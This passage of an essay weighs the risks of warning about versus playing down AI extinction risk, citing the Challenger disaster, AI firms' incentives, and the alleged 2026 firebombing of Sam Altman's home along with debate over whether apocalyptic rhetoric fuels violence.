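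That answer works less well for a complete halt. The New Humanist article calls for laws to have a fixed expiry date, which the AI Act lacks. But someone who thinks that a single mistake could kill everyone won't want a ban to lapse automatically. A compromise might be to require legislators to vote every few years on whether to keep the ban. Supporters would have to keep making their case, and they could lose the vote.

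### Reassurance from people who profit

False reassurance can kill people too. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the seals in its booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials, who were under pressure to launch, objected. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. Price recounts that NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100, roughly a thousand times higher.

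AI companies have a similar reason to play down danger, since safety rules could delay their products, but they don't always do so. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes, and according to *Nature*, such talk benefits the companies. A financial motive therefore can't show whether a company's alarm or its reassurance is false. It is more useful to look at evidence outsiders can check, such as test results and incident reports. Voluntary promises should likewise reassure people only if someone independent can see whether companies keep them.

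The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If a warning is wrong, people lose some of AI's benefits for a while, which could cause deaths if it delays new medicines. They can still discover the mistake and change course, but they couldn't if they were wrongly reassured and AI caused extinction.

### Violence and threats

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors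 and listed names and addresses.

The evidence connecting the suspect to fear of extinction is fairly strong. The document discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had also written about extinction on his blog. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them. PauseAI says he had no other involvement, and its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence.

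It is much less clear that warnings caused the attack. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the lawyer is right, Moreno-Gama might have become violent over something else even if he had never heard of AI risk. In June, police were also looking into whether a woman had helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

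Other incidents have different or unclear motives. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". The incident suggests anger about a local project rather than fear of extinction. In 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices because of a member of the protest group Stop AI. In a statement that Techdirt quotes, the group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police.

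In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams (2026) argues that apocalyptic language "may be worsening" political violence. She notes that other violent movements, such as the Islamic State, have used visions of the end of the world to justify extreme acts. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. These cases make her claim plausible, but they can't show how many attacks would have happened without the warnings.

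An ordinary message experiment could not detect a rare violent response to warnings about AI. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 39% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, which is roughly 100 million adults. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. But if warnings made one in 10 million of these people violent, there would be ten attackers, and a trial with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss the effect.

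Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear". This is sensible advice against exaggeration, but it gives little guidance to people who think the facts are frightening. Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reports that Altman called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after the attack, but also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified.

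A sincere speaker can estimate the danger accurately and still take care over what she implies people should do. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act. It has an interest in saying so, since it offers such a way, but one of the suspect's blog posts fits the claim. He wrote that "a few insecure men at the top" had already made the choice for everyone, and asked whether people should just let it happen. A warning that ends by asking people to support a bill at least offers them a peaceful way to act.

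The title of another essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, suggests a reply to anyone who thinks the stakes justify an attack. Killing one executive wouldn't stop the other companies, while a law could bind them all. Campaigners who want to use anger have particular reason to make this clear. They can criticise a company's decisions and name the people responsible without implying that getting rid of those people is the solution.
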